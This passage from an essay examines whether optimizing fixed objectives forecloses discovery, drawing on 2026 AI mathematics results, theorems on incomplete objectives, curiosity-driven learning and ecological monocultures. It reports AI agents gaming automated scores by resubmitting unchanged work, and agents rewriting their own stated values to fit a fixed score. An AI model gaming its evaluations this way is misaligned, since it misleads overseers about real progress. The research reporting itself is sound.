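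The algorithm also stops finding new kinds of solution once it has filled every cell it can reach, though it can still improve the solutions it has. Some systems avoid this by changing the test. POET adds new courses. Digital Red Queen, which *DEI* (2026) describes, evolves programs that fight one another in the game Core War and keeps each round's champion as an opponent for later rounds. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve practice problems for a language model, aiming for problems that are hard but still solvable. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no grid to fill, but it measures progress on fixed benchmarks and cannot change its own rule for choosing parents.

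Some researchers have tried to replace hand-picked dimensions with learned ones. Wang and colleagues describe the Innovation Engine, which evolved pictures and used an image-recognition network to sort them. For each category, it kept the picture that the network classified with the highest confidence. Successful pictures often descended from pictures in seemingly unrelated categories. The designers didn't have to define each category by hand, but the network had learned the categories from images that people had labeled.

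A language model can also judge what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues cite OMNI ("Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness") as an example of a model used in place of human judgment. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places OMNI and its successor, OMNI-EPIC, among systems that aim for "human-aligned interestingness". *ShinkaEvolve* uses a language model more narrowly, to check whether a new program really differs from earlier ones.

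Such a judge could recognize a difference that no designer had listed. But it learned from what people have already found interesting, so it is another measure of present human values. A single judge's taste may also be too narrow, since the AI version of Picbreeder matched the variety of the human collection only when the models had many different personalities.

People can change their minds about what to look for as results come in. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often couldn't have written these down at the start, because they discovered the need for them only when they saw what the search produced.

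## Discoveries by AI systems with fixed, checkable goals

Someone who gives an AI system an open mathematical problem can usually skip those months of adjusting the goal, because mathematicians know what would count as a solution before anyone knows how to find one. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of such problems, including some that specialists had worked on for decades. These results are the strongest evidence against the discovery claim if it means that a fixed goal prevents discovery.

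### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find out whether any assignment meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some fixed c above zero, no algorithm can always finish in fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Computer scientists have since used this assumption to derive minimum running times for many other problems.

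In October 2026 models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a comparatively small factor, its running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive c. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is still 0.66 when there are 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) variables, and it reaches 0.13 only when the number of variables has about 3,000 digits. The discovery changed what people know about computation, but in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method in practice.

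Although people had posed the question, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after generating 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with the model on the presentation. The bibliography includes three works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, which suggests that the argument uses algebra far outside the usual 3-SAT literature.

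Both companies' models also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but it still refutes the hypothesis. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs for human readers.

### A conjecture about quantum computers

Some quantum algorithms need to read exponentially less of their input than any ordinary algorithm, but most known examples rely on a hidden pattern in the input. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials that, if true, would rule out such savings for yes-or-no questions about random input.

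The probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits. Its degree, d, is at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads the input. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f only when x₂ is 1, so x₁ has an influence of 0.02, as does x₂.

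The conjecture was that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of 1/d, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, check what remains uncertain, and repeat. Soon the unread bits hardly affect the answer.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran an unreleased Anthropic model inside its own research system. The system completed a proof on the third day of the run, and the proof was verified in Lean. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the proof and wrote an exposition of it. They told PSI that it draws on and extends several existing lines of work and combines them "in a rather magical way". PSI credits ideas in the proof to Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, among others, so the novelty lay largely in combining existing ideas.

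Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he does not know how much PSI's system added to what the model could do alone. He also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture within some more years. If so, the AI found the proof sooner than people would have, which is a weaker achievement than finding one they could not have found.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

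On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company chose the problems from questions that mathematicians had already posed, but gave the model little further direction. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute use at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

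According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the manuscripts fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent. In 78 cases the answer was a counterexample, which shows that a general statement is false. At the time of the paper, 42 percent of the results had complete Lean proofs, and OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts.

One manuscript proves the unique games conjecture, which implies that for a large class of optimization problems, it is intractable to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. The manuscript comes with a Lean proof. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes the first reaction of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years. The proof uses a new code, a way of writing information that makes errors detectable, built by a strange recursive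 construction. The code differs from the two familiar alternatives that Moshkovitz names. Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI.

Another result, on matrix multiplication, contradicted what many specialists expected. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n raised to some power, and researchers had looked for the lowest possible power since the late 1960s. This question is far more general than the 4-by-4 case in which AlphaEvolve saved one multiplication. The October manuscripts showed that a power of 9/4 was enough, and in November OpenAI proved that no lower power is possible. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who had been extremely confident that the answer was 2.

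### A fixed test with an open route

A proof checker tests only whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, so a proof's ugliness or resemblance to known proofs doesn't affect the result. A panel of mathematicians rating the unique games manuscript on a first reading would probably have marked it down, and a model trained on such ratings would learn to avoid writing anything like it. The proof's strange code made no difference to the Lean check.

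Checkable goals answer part of an objection from the humanities. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (Hua and Raley, 2026) argues that an optimization procedure can measure how improbable a text is but can't distinguish error from invention. This seems right for poems and essays. In mathematics, a proof checker can catch errors, so a developer can let a model try improbable proofs and reject the ones that fail. The checker still can't distinguish a new idea from a correct but routine calculation.

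The checker doesn't guide the search for a proof, so the model has to rely on what it has already learned. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows how useful that knowledge can be, since it combines results from several branches of mathematics. These successes are therefore weak evidence about a system that starts with a fixed goal but without such knowledge.

Even here, specifying the goal takes some judgment. Lean checks a proof of a formal statement, but someone has to make sure that the statement matches the original question, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a mistranslated conjecture. For the 3-SAT result, Anthropic had AI models compare the formal proof with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Translating a conjecture correctly is a much smaller problem than specifying human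 values, because mathematicians can usually agree on what a conjecture means.

A proof can also be correct without anyone having learned much from it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize the work of understanding them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of new things with them. The definition of open-endedness requires results to be learnable for an observer as well as surprising, and the expositions by O'Donnell and others make these results learnable for people.

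### Does training on correct answers add new abilities?

The 2026 results don't settle a dispute about how models became this capable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards to see whether the training let them solve new problems or only made them more reliable on problems they could already solve. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more of the problems when given very many attempts.

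The arithmetic behind this is simple. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises the first to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a first attempt rises from 2 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts, the base model solves each problem about 99 percent of the time, while the trained model solves only the first, so its average is 50 percent.

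Later papers dispute how far this generalizes. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the base model failed at every attempt. Wen, Liu and colleagues argued the same year that base models sometimes reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, which inflates their score over many attempts. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage. The overtraining that Chen, Zheng and colleagues describe could also hide real gains.

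Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to be able to do something. With unlimited attempts, a base model could produce almost any proof, but nobody can run a trillion trillion attempts. Yue and colleagues' result is a good reason to worry that training narrows a model's search within a practical number of attempts. It doesn't show that trained systems can only repeat what is known, since there was no known proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture for a model to repeat. It is unclear how much of that success came from training on correct answers and how much from longer reasoning or a better base model.

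### Choosing problems and judging ideas

In all three cases, people had posed the problem and decided that it mattered. Some specialists and graduate students had organized their whole research programs around the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Leech and colleagues note that the October results covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. So models can rank problems by importance, but people had already posed and discussed the problems on this list.

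Inventing concepts is harder to classify. The code in the unique games proof is a new mathematical object that apparently no person suggested, but the model built it for one proof. A concept such as influence is valuable because it lets people ask questions they could not have asked before, and it is too early to know whether the new code will do the same. Moshkovitz suspects that a proof using a more natural code may exist.

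Fortnow believes that solving P versus NP, which asks roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, will need new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. The problem was still open on December 3, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) appeared, and Fortnow (2026) had observed in *Open No More* that none of the October results brought an answer any closer. But in 2022 Fortnow thought that AI was a long way from filling in the details of a research paper's proofs, and now admits to not having imagined that it would soon find the proofs itself. That record is a reason not to put much weight on the new forecast.

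Some direct evidence on judgment comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), in which models chose between the two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

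With 92 pairs, the score from random guessing has a standard error of about five percentage points. The best model's 60 percent is therefore only about two standard errors above chance, and a score slightly below 50 percent may reflect chance rather than bad taste. The labels also reflect opinions of the proposals rather than how well they turned out. Still, the newer models showed no sign of catching up with people.

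This fits the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) that the gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks is growing. *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) adds that OpenAI disclosed too little about its method for anyone to tell whether the success extends beyond fields with automatic checks. One small test of taste can't establish that the gap is growing, but it does suggest that an AI system can be good at proving things without being good at choosing what to prove.

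### Asking for surprising proposals

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a test of whether AI agents that invent training methods produce more original ideas when asked to. Each agent tried to reduce one fault in a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). It proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score on several tests of that fault, and tried again.

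Left to themselves, the agents converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each fault. Scores still kept rising while the diversity of methods stayed flat or fell slightly. Across the ten faults, wider exploration was not associated with better scores.

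For two of the faults, the researchers then added a filter that accepted only proposals that another language model judged novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Ideas from experienced human researchers scored 36 and 41, about the same as the agents' unfiltered ideas, though an AI judge assigned these scores.

The filtered search did as well as the unfiltered one or better on the tests that the agents were trying to improve. In a separate audit, which used simulated conversations to try to provoke bad behavior, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. These results show that novelty need not reduce performance and can sometimes lead to a better method, but two faults are too few to show how often.

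The agents also beat the best human proposal on all seven faults for which people had offered one. They had an advantage, because only they could revise their methods after seeing scores. The scores were also easier to cheat than a proof check. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted unchanged work to get a higher score by chance.

People had chosen the ten faults and the tests that measured them. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no test, because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. The agents would have no score to improve for those faults, and a filter for novel methods would not help, because it looks for new ways to fix a known fault.

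## Variety, novelty and unlisted goods in an objective

An obvious reply to the worry that optimization forecloses novelty is that the objective was wrong. If people value variety and discovery, a correct statement of their values would include both, and an optimizer would pursue them as it would any other value.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a version of this argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He describes a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Yudkowsky concludes that the future will be surprising and varied only if whatever shapes it wants surprise and variety. People who would rather not bind the future to human values usually hope it will be strange and wonderful, which is itself a human value.

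Yudkowsky argues that most optimizers would explore only while they expected to gain from it, so the need to explore would not by itself give them something like boredom. Suppose an agent has one experience a day, and an untried one is equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1. If the best so far has quality b, trying a new one instead of repeating it lowers that day's quality by b − ½ on average and raises each later day's by (1 − b)²/2 on average. With 1,000 days to follow, exploring stops being worthwhile once b reaches about 0.97, which takes about a month. The agent then repeats the best experience it has found for the rest of its time. With a million days to follow, it would explore for about 1,000 days, or 0.1% of the time. An agent in a changing world would have more reason to keep exploring, but only as much as its other goals required.

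### When the best outcome is a mixture

Variety can arise without boredom. If each additional unit of a good adds less value than the one before, the best use of a budget is usually a mixture of goods.

Suppose an optimizer divides one unit of resources between goods x and y. If their value is x + 0.8y, everything goes to x, for the same reason that expected reward favors a single answer. If their value is √x + 0.8√y, the last bit of each good must add equally much, since otherwise shifting resources would help. That requires

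1/(2√x) = 0.8/(2√y), so y = 0.64x.

About 61 percent of the budget goes to x and 39 percent to y. The split depends on how fast returns diminish. It is about 90 to 10 with x^0.9 + 0.8y^0.9, and 56 to 44 with logarithms. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) proves more generally that under logarithmic value, the best split is proportional to the weights on the goods.

So a maximizer can produce a mixture even if its objective doesn't reward variety. But the mixture is as fixed as the single good was. If x is music and y is food, the optimizer chooses 61 percent music and 39 percent food every year, and the formula allows every concert to be the same.

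A good that is missing from the formula gets none of the budget. Suppose people would also value a third good, z, at 0.9√z, but nobody has thought of it yet. Moving one percent of the budget to z would add 0.09 to the true value and reduce the value from x and y by less than 0.007. Diminishing returns make the omission worse at the margin, because the first bit of a neglected good adds much more value than the last bit of a plentiful one.

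### How much does an omission cost?

In that example, people get about 18 percent less value than they could have if z is left out. If value were logarithmic in each good, having none of one good would make the total negative infinity. *Value is Fragile* claims that losing a single dimension of value could leave the future worth nothing. That would follow if values multiply, so that one zero cancels the rest, but not if they add up. The essay mostly refers readers to Yudkowsky's earlier posts for a defense of the claim.

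In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether a future that is good by ordinary standards would be close to the best one possible. If value is unbounded and grows in proportion to resources, the best future devotes nearly everything to whatever yields the most value per unit of resources, and a future that uses its resources on something half as good loses half the value. If value has an upper limit that is easy to approach, many different futures could come close to it. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a near-best future is a narrow target on many bounded views too, for instance if the value of good things is limited but bad things can still count heavily.

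*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann for a limit on value. If value were unbounded, then for any probability, some prize would be so good that a gamble offering that chance of winning it, and a terrible outcome otherwise, would be better than a long and happy life. Aumann finds this unreasonable. Many people would agree, but the argument is about gambles and doesn't settle how to value a large civilization.

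A limit on total value does not by itself produce variety. If total value is 1 − exp[−(x + 0.8y)], it can never exceed 1, but the optimum still puts all resources into x. The limit does reduce the loss from choosing badly. With ten units of resources, putting them all into y instead of x loses about 0.03 percent of the value, compared with 20 percent if value is x + 0.8y. Mixtures come from diminishing returns to each good separately, which don't require a limit. For example, √x has diminishing returns but grows without bound.

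### A theorem about what the list leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove conditions under which an incomplete objective does lasting damage. In their model, the optimizer's objective includes only some of the attributes people care about. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on limited resources.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four amounts. Because attention is limited, the squares of these amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement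 quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Partway | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective helps at first, because revenue and engagement quality are scarce. Past the midpoint, every further gain in the score does more harm than good. Someone who tested the system early would conclude that the objective was sound.

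Here the damage is limited because no attribute can fall below zero, but the theorem covers cases where the damage is unlimited. Its main condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given standard. This holds, for example, if resource use and benefits add up across attributes, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below any given level, even with a better optimization algorithm.

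The theorem depends on the model's assumption that every attribute always uses resources, which means the optimizer gains by cutting whatever the objective leaves out. But some unlisted goods are by-products of pursuing the objective. A search for proofs may turn up ideas that are useful elsewhere, and the searcher gains nothing by suppressing them, so the theorem is no reason to expect such goods to vanish.

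### The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove

If the optimizer must hold every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown. Holding diversity constant protects existing variety, but the same constraint hinders discovery because any unmentioned good that nobody has produced yet would remain at zero.

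The other remedy is to let people change the objective while the optimizer runs. This fails against an optimizer that destroys a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain, since switching it off immediately then gives the best guaranteed result. But if the optimizer wastes nothing and cuts omitted goods only to produce more of the listed ones, people can list the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, let the optimizer make a limited change, and revise the list. Each step brings an improvement as long as the world doesn't change too fast for people to react. In the recommender example, that means listing revenue and engagement quality at the start and stopping when all four amounts reach 5.

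Combining the two remedies can lead to the best possible state. People list only the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin, the optimizer trades one against the other while leaving the rest unchanged, and the process repeats. The proof requires standard assumptions about the shapes of the cost and value functions, and people who can tell how much each attribute matters now. They must know that the attribute exists, though they don't need to foresee the whole future. The proof also assumes that their underlying values stay the same, so it does not cover people who come to care about something new.

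### How long would a complete list be?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate the minimum information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to maximize. They define a catastrophe as falling below a chosen level of value. The minimum is D/p bits, where D measures the gap between that level and roughly what an agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary objective. The denominator, p, is a capable agent's best chance, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one specific outcome.

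If those two levels are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is a feasible amount. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the figure could be millions or billions of terabytes, because identifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes. By their formula, safe outcomes would then have to be far rarer than one in a billion. Nobody has measured how rare they are, so the theorem supports the worry that a complete list could be impossibly long, but doesn't show that it is.

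The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the minimum stays large, but they leave more realistic generalization to later work.

They also prove that an agent under a strong enough penalty for leaving its default behavior can do better than that default, even when its objective contains very little information. The penalty has the same form as the KL penalty in language model training. This penalty makes a poor objective safer by limiting how far the agent can pursue it, but that also limits what the agent can find.

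### Paying for novelty

Designers can reward novelty itself instead of listing every good. A common curiosity bonus gives an agent extra reward whenever it fails to predict what it sees next. The bonus draws the agent toward unfamiliar places and fades as they become familiar.

The bonus fails when something stays unpredictable forever. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television made the agent much slower to learn its way to the goal. An agent keeps receiving this kind of bonus for watching random noise, even though noise doesn't meet the definition of open-endedness.

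A better bonus rewards the fall in prediction error. If the error for random static stays at 1.0 while the error for a new room falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the agent earns nothing for the static and 0.6 for the room. This solves the problem of noise, but an agent could still earn the bonus by memorizing an endless supply of telephone numbers, which are new and learnable but almost never worth learning.

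Novelty search had a similar weakness when robots could wander outside the maze. *Value is Fragile* describes the extreme case of a mind that wants the feeling of discovery and arranges to have it constantly without discovering anything. A reward for novelty has to specify which new things matter, which brings back the original difficulty.

### Coding agents with different values

Novelty can also enter an objective as advice about how to work, while a separate test determines success. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave copies of the same Claude model short statements of different human values. They based the statements on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, in which openness to change opposes conservation. They told the openness agent to maintain several approaches and prefer bold changes to small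 ones, and the conservation agent to take the smallest well-tested step and treat a solved problem as finished.

Each agent improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Liang and colleagues ran every set of values ten times on each of six tasks. One control group got a sentence telling them they had no values, and the other got an irrelevant text about things like rain and birdsong. In one task, the program had to draw a polygon around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. The table gives averages for the final programs.

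| Values | Score on new cases | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 1,771 |
| None | 550,220 | 949 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 869 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 395 |

Every openness run on this task beat every conservation run. The conservation agents all wrote programs that built the polygon from columns, while the openness agents all wrote more flexible searches that could produce other shapes. Across all six tasks, an openness run would beat a conservation run in roughly four out of five random pairings. Openness had the highest average on every task except 2048, a game of sliding numbered tiles.

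Liang and colleagues used that game to test whether values matter more when agents have more freedom. Average scores under the different values and controls spanned 1.81 standard deviations when agents could write the whole program, but only 0.70 when they could just adjust the settings of a fixed search engine. This fits the idea that values matter most where the task leaves choices open, but the result comes from one game. Openness and conservation also scored about the same when agents wrote the whole program. Much of the spread in that version came from a third set of values, concern for others, which scored poorly. The irrelevant text also lowered scores significantly in that version, so not all of the spread comes from the values.

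The experiment is decent evidence that telling an agent to value change can help it reach a fixed goal. It is weaker evidence about openness as a value, since "keep several approaches alive" is practical advice about searching. When Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement in the language of three ethical theories, all three versions scored lower than the original. On the weakest model they tried, the advantage of openness over conservation disappeared.

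Valuing novelty also did not make the agents very different from one another. Programs written under the same values resembled each other more often than chance would predict, and all ten openness runs on the fish task moved to the same broad class of methods. When copies of a model are told to try something new, they can all choose the same new approach.

In a further test on that task, agents could rewrite their own values. The differences in score shrank to about a third of their earlier size, and most of the revised statements became highly specific to the task. The agents were adapting their values to a score that people had fixed, which is very different from moral growth.

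### Setting something aside for the unlisted

Better specification can solve the problem of variety among goods that people already recognize. Designers can give each good diminishing returns, ask for differences within each kind, and reward exploration. They can also reserve resources for goods nobody has named. In the earlier example with x, y and the unknown good z, reserving a tenth of the budget lowers total value by about 5 percent if z never turns up. If z turns up and gets the reserve, total value rises by about 17 percent. With these numbers, the reserve is worth having if the chance of finding z is better than about one in four.

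But somebody has to recognize that z is valuable. If the optimizer judges z by its existing list, z scores zero and the reserve is wasted. Yudkowsky's version of the reply allows for this, because he wants the future to inherit people's "metamorals", the standards by which they revise their morals, as well as their present values. Those standards are harder to write down than a preference for varied music, and people often discover them only by arguing about a new case. A system that remained uncertain about its objective would have a reason to keep consulting people.

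## What ecology shows about selecting for a single yield

Foresters, fishing authorities and plant breeders maximized simple measures of yield long before language models existed. In several well-documented cases, this worked well for years or decades before the damage appeared.

### Timber, fish and corn

In the late eighteenth century, German foresters began to manage woodland for a steady, measurable supply of timber. They replaced many mixed forests with even-aged stands of a single species, often Norway spruce. Spruce grows fast and straight, which makes it ideal for construction, according to the German broadcaster DW.

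The first plantings did well, partly because they drew on soil that the old forests had built up. Later generations often grew more slowly. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott quotes a forester who put the loss at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters were already warning about disease and poor soil in the 1880s.

More sudden damage came in the past decade. Science's *Forest Fight* describes a forest of nearly 500 hectares in eastern Germany where a storm felled many of the spruces in January 2018. Three years of record drought weakened the survivors, and bark beetles spread to them from the dead trees. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that spruce stocks across the country fell by 17 percent between 2012 and 2022, and forecasts that stocks and supply will be half their former size from 2050.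 Context's *How German engineers are building future-proof forests* reports that the dieback also hurt tourism in the Sauerland, a hilly region popular with hikers.

Spruce copes badly with drought, and whole hillsides of trees died together because they were all spruce. Planting a single species can't be the whole explanation, because foresters also grow much of Germany's pine in uniform stands, and pine stocks rose by 24 million cubic meters over the same ten years.

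In fisheries, the usual target has been the maximum sustained yield, the largest catch that a stock can support year after year. Tsikliras and Froese (2019) trace its formulation to the 1930s and report that the vast majority of regional management bodies have adopted it. In the simplest model, a stock of size N grows each year by

rN(1 − N/K),

where r is its growth rate when fish are scarce and K is the largest stock that the environment can support. Growth is fastest when N is half of K, so managers get the largest lasting catch, rK/4, by holding the stock at that size.

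The biologist Peter Larkin attacked this target in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977). He objected, among other things, that a fleet often catches several stocks at once, and a fishing rate that suits the productive ones can destroy the others. Suppose two stocks each have a K of 1,000 tonnes, but one has an r of 0.8 and the other an r of 0.1. If the fleet catches both at the same rate, its largest sustainable catch is 200 tonnes a year, which requires taking 40 percent of the fish annually. The slow-growing stock can't replace such losses and dies out. The largest sustainable catch that keeps both stocks is only about 89 tonnes a year. So even if the best total catch is calculated accurately, aiming for it can wipe out a stock. A 1995 United Nations agreement treats the fishing rate that gives the maximum yield as a limit rather than a target, which leaves a margin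 for error but would not by itself save the slow-growing stock in this example.

American corn breeders wanted to make seed production cheaper. They produce hybrid seed by crossing two lines, and they must keep the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which carry the pollen. Plants with Texas cytoplasm, a variant of the cell material outside the nucleus, produce no working pollen, so their tassels can stay on. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* reports that almost all American hybrid corn had this cytoplasm by 1970. It describes an epidemic in this corn and a similar one in oats after breeders introduced a different gene.

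That year a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread through the crop. This race was exceptionally damaging to plants with Texas cytoplasm. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15 percent of the crop, worth about $1 billion at the time. Counting the hybrids on sale would not have revealed the danger, because hybrids with different nuclear genes shared the same cytoplasm.

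In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024), Bruns argues that the episode was bad luck rather than a grievous error by breeders. The epidemic lasted one year, and the technology that caused it had been an improvement. He notes, however, that researchers had discovered the new race of the fungus in the Philippines in 1961, eight years before it appeared in the American Corn Belt. Although the blight's timing was a matter of luck, it could attack so much corn because the crop's cytoplasm was uniform.

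### Control that removes variation

Holling and Meffe (1996) give a general account of such failures in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*. Managers reduce natural variation to make a resource more predictable. This works at first, so industries come to rely on the steady supply, and agencies concentrate on delivering it more efficiently. Meanwhile, the ecosystem loses its ability to recover from shocks. Fire suppression is a standard example, because preventing small fires lets fuel build up for a large one.

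Holling and Meffe write that this style of management assumes a problem is clearly bounded, fairly simple and roughly linear. They propose a "Golden Rule" of keeping the critical types and ranges of natural variation. The rule is hard to apply in advance because managers must know which variation is critical, and few people before 1970 would have included variation in corn cytoplasm.

The account fits the spruce forests well but corn less well, because the corn industry recovered quickly. Breeders turned to other seed stocks, although North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes that these performed somewhat worse and that workers had to remove the tassels by hand again.

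### How a mixture can help

A mixture of species can produce more than a single species if the species use different resources. For instance, deep-rooted and shallow-rooted plants draw water from different layers of soil. Some species also help others, as when legumes add nitrogen to the soil. Ecologists call the combination of these two effects complementarity.

A mixture can also be more reliable if its species fail at different times. Suppose n species each supply an equal share of the total, each would have variance σ² if it supplied everything, and every pair has correlation r. The variance of the total is then

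σ²[1/n + r(1 − 1/n)].

The first term comes from the species' separate fluctuations and the second from their rising and falling together. With ten species, the variance falls to 10 percent of σ² if r is 0, but only to 55 percent if r is 0.5. Even a thousand species at r = 0.5 would lower it only to about 50 percent. If r is 1, extra species don't help at all, and hybrids that shared Texas cytoplasm came close to this when the blight arrived.

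Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau developed this idea into the insurance hypothesis in 1999. In their model, diversity can raise average output over time as well as steady it. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common. Species A yields 10 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, while species B yields 3 and 7. Species A averages 6 and species B averages 5. A mixture that always stays half and half averages 5.5, so it is steadier than species A but less productive. If the species better suited to each year takes over the field, the average rises to 8.5. This requires both species to survive their bad years and to spread quickly when conditions change.

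### The grassland experiments

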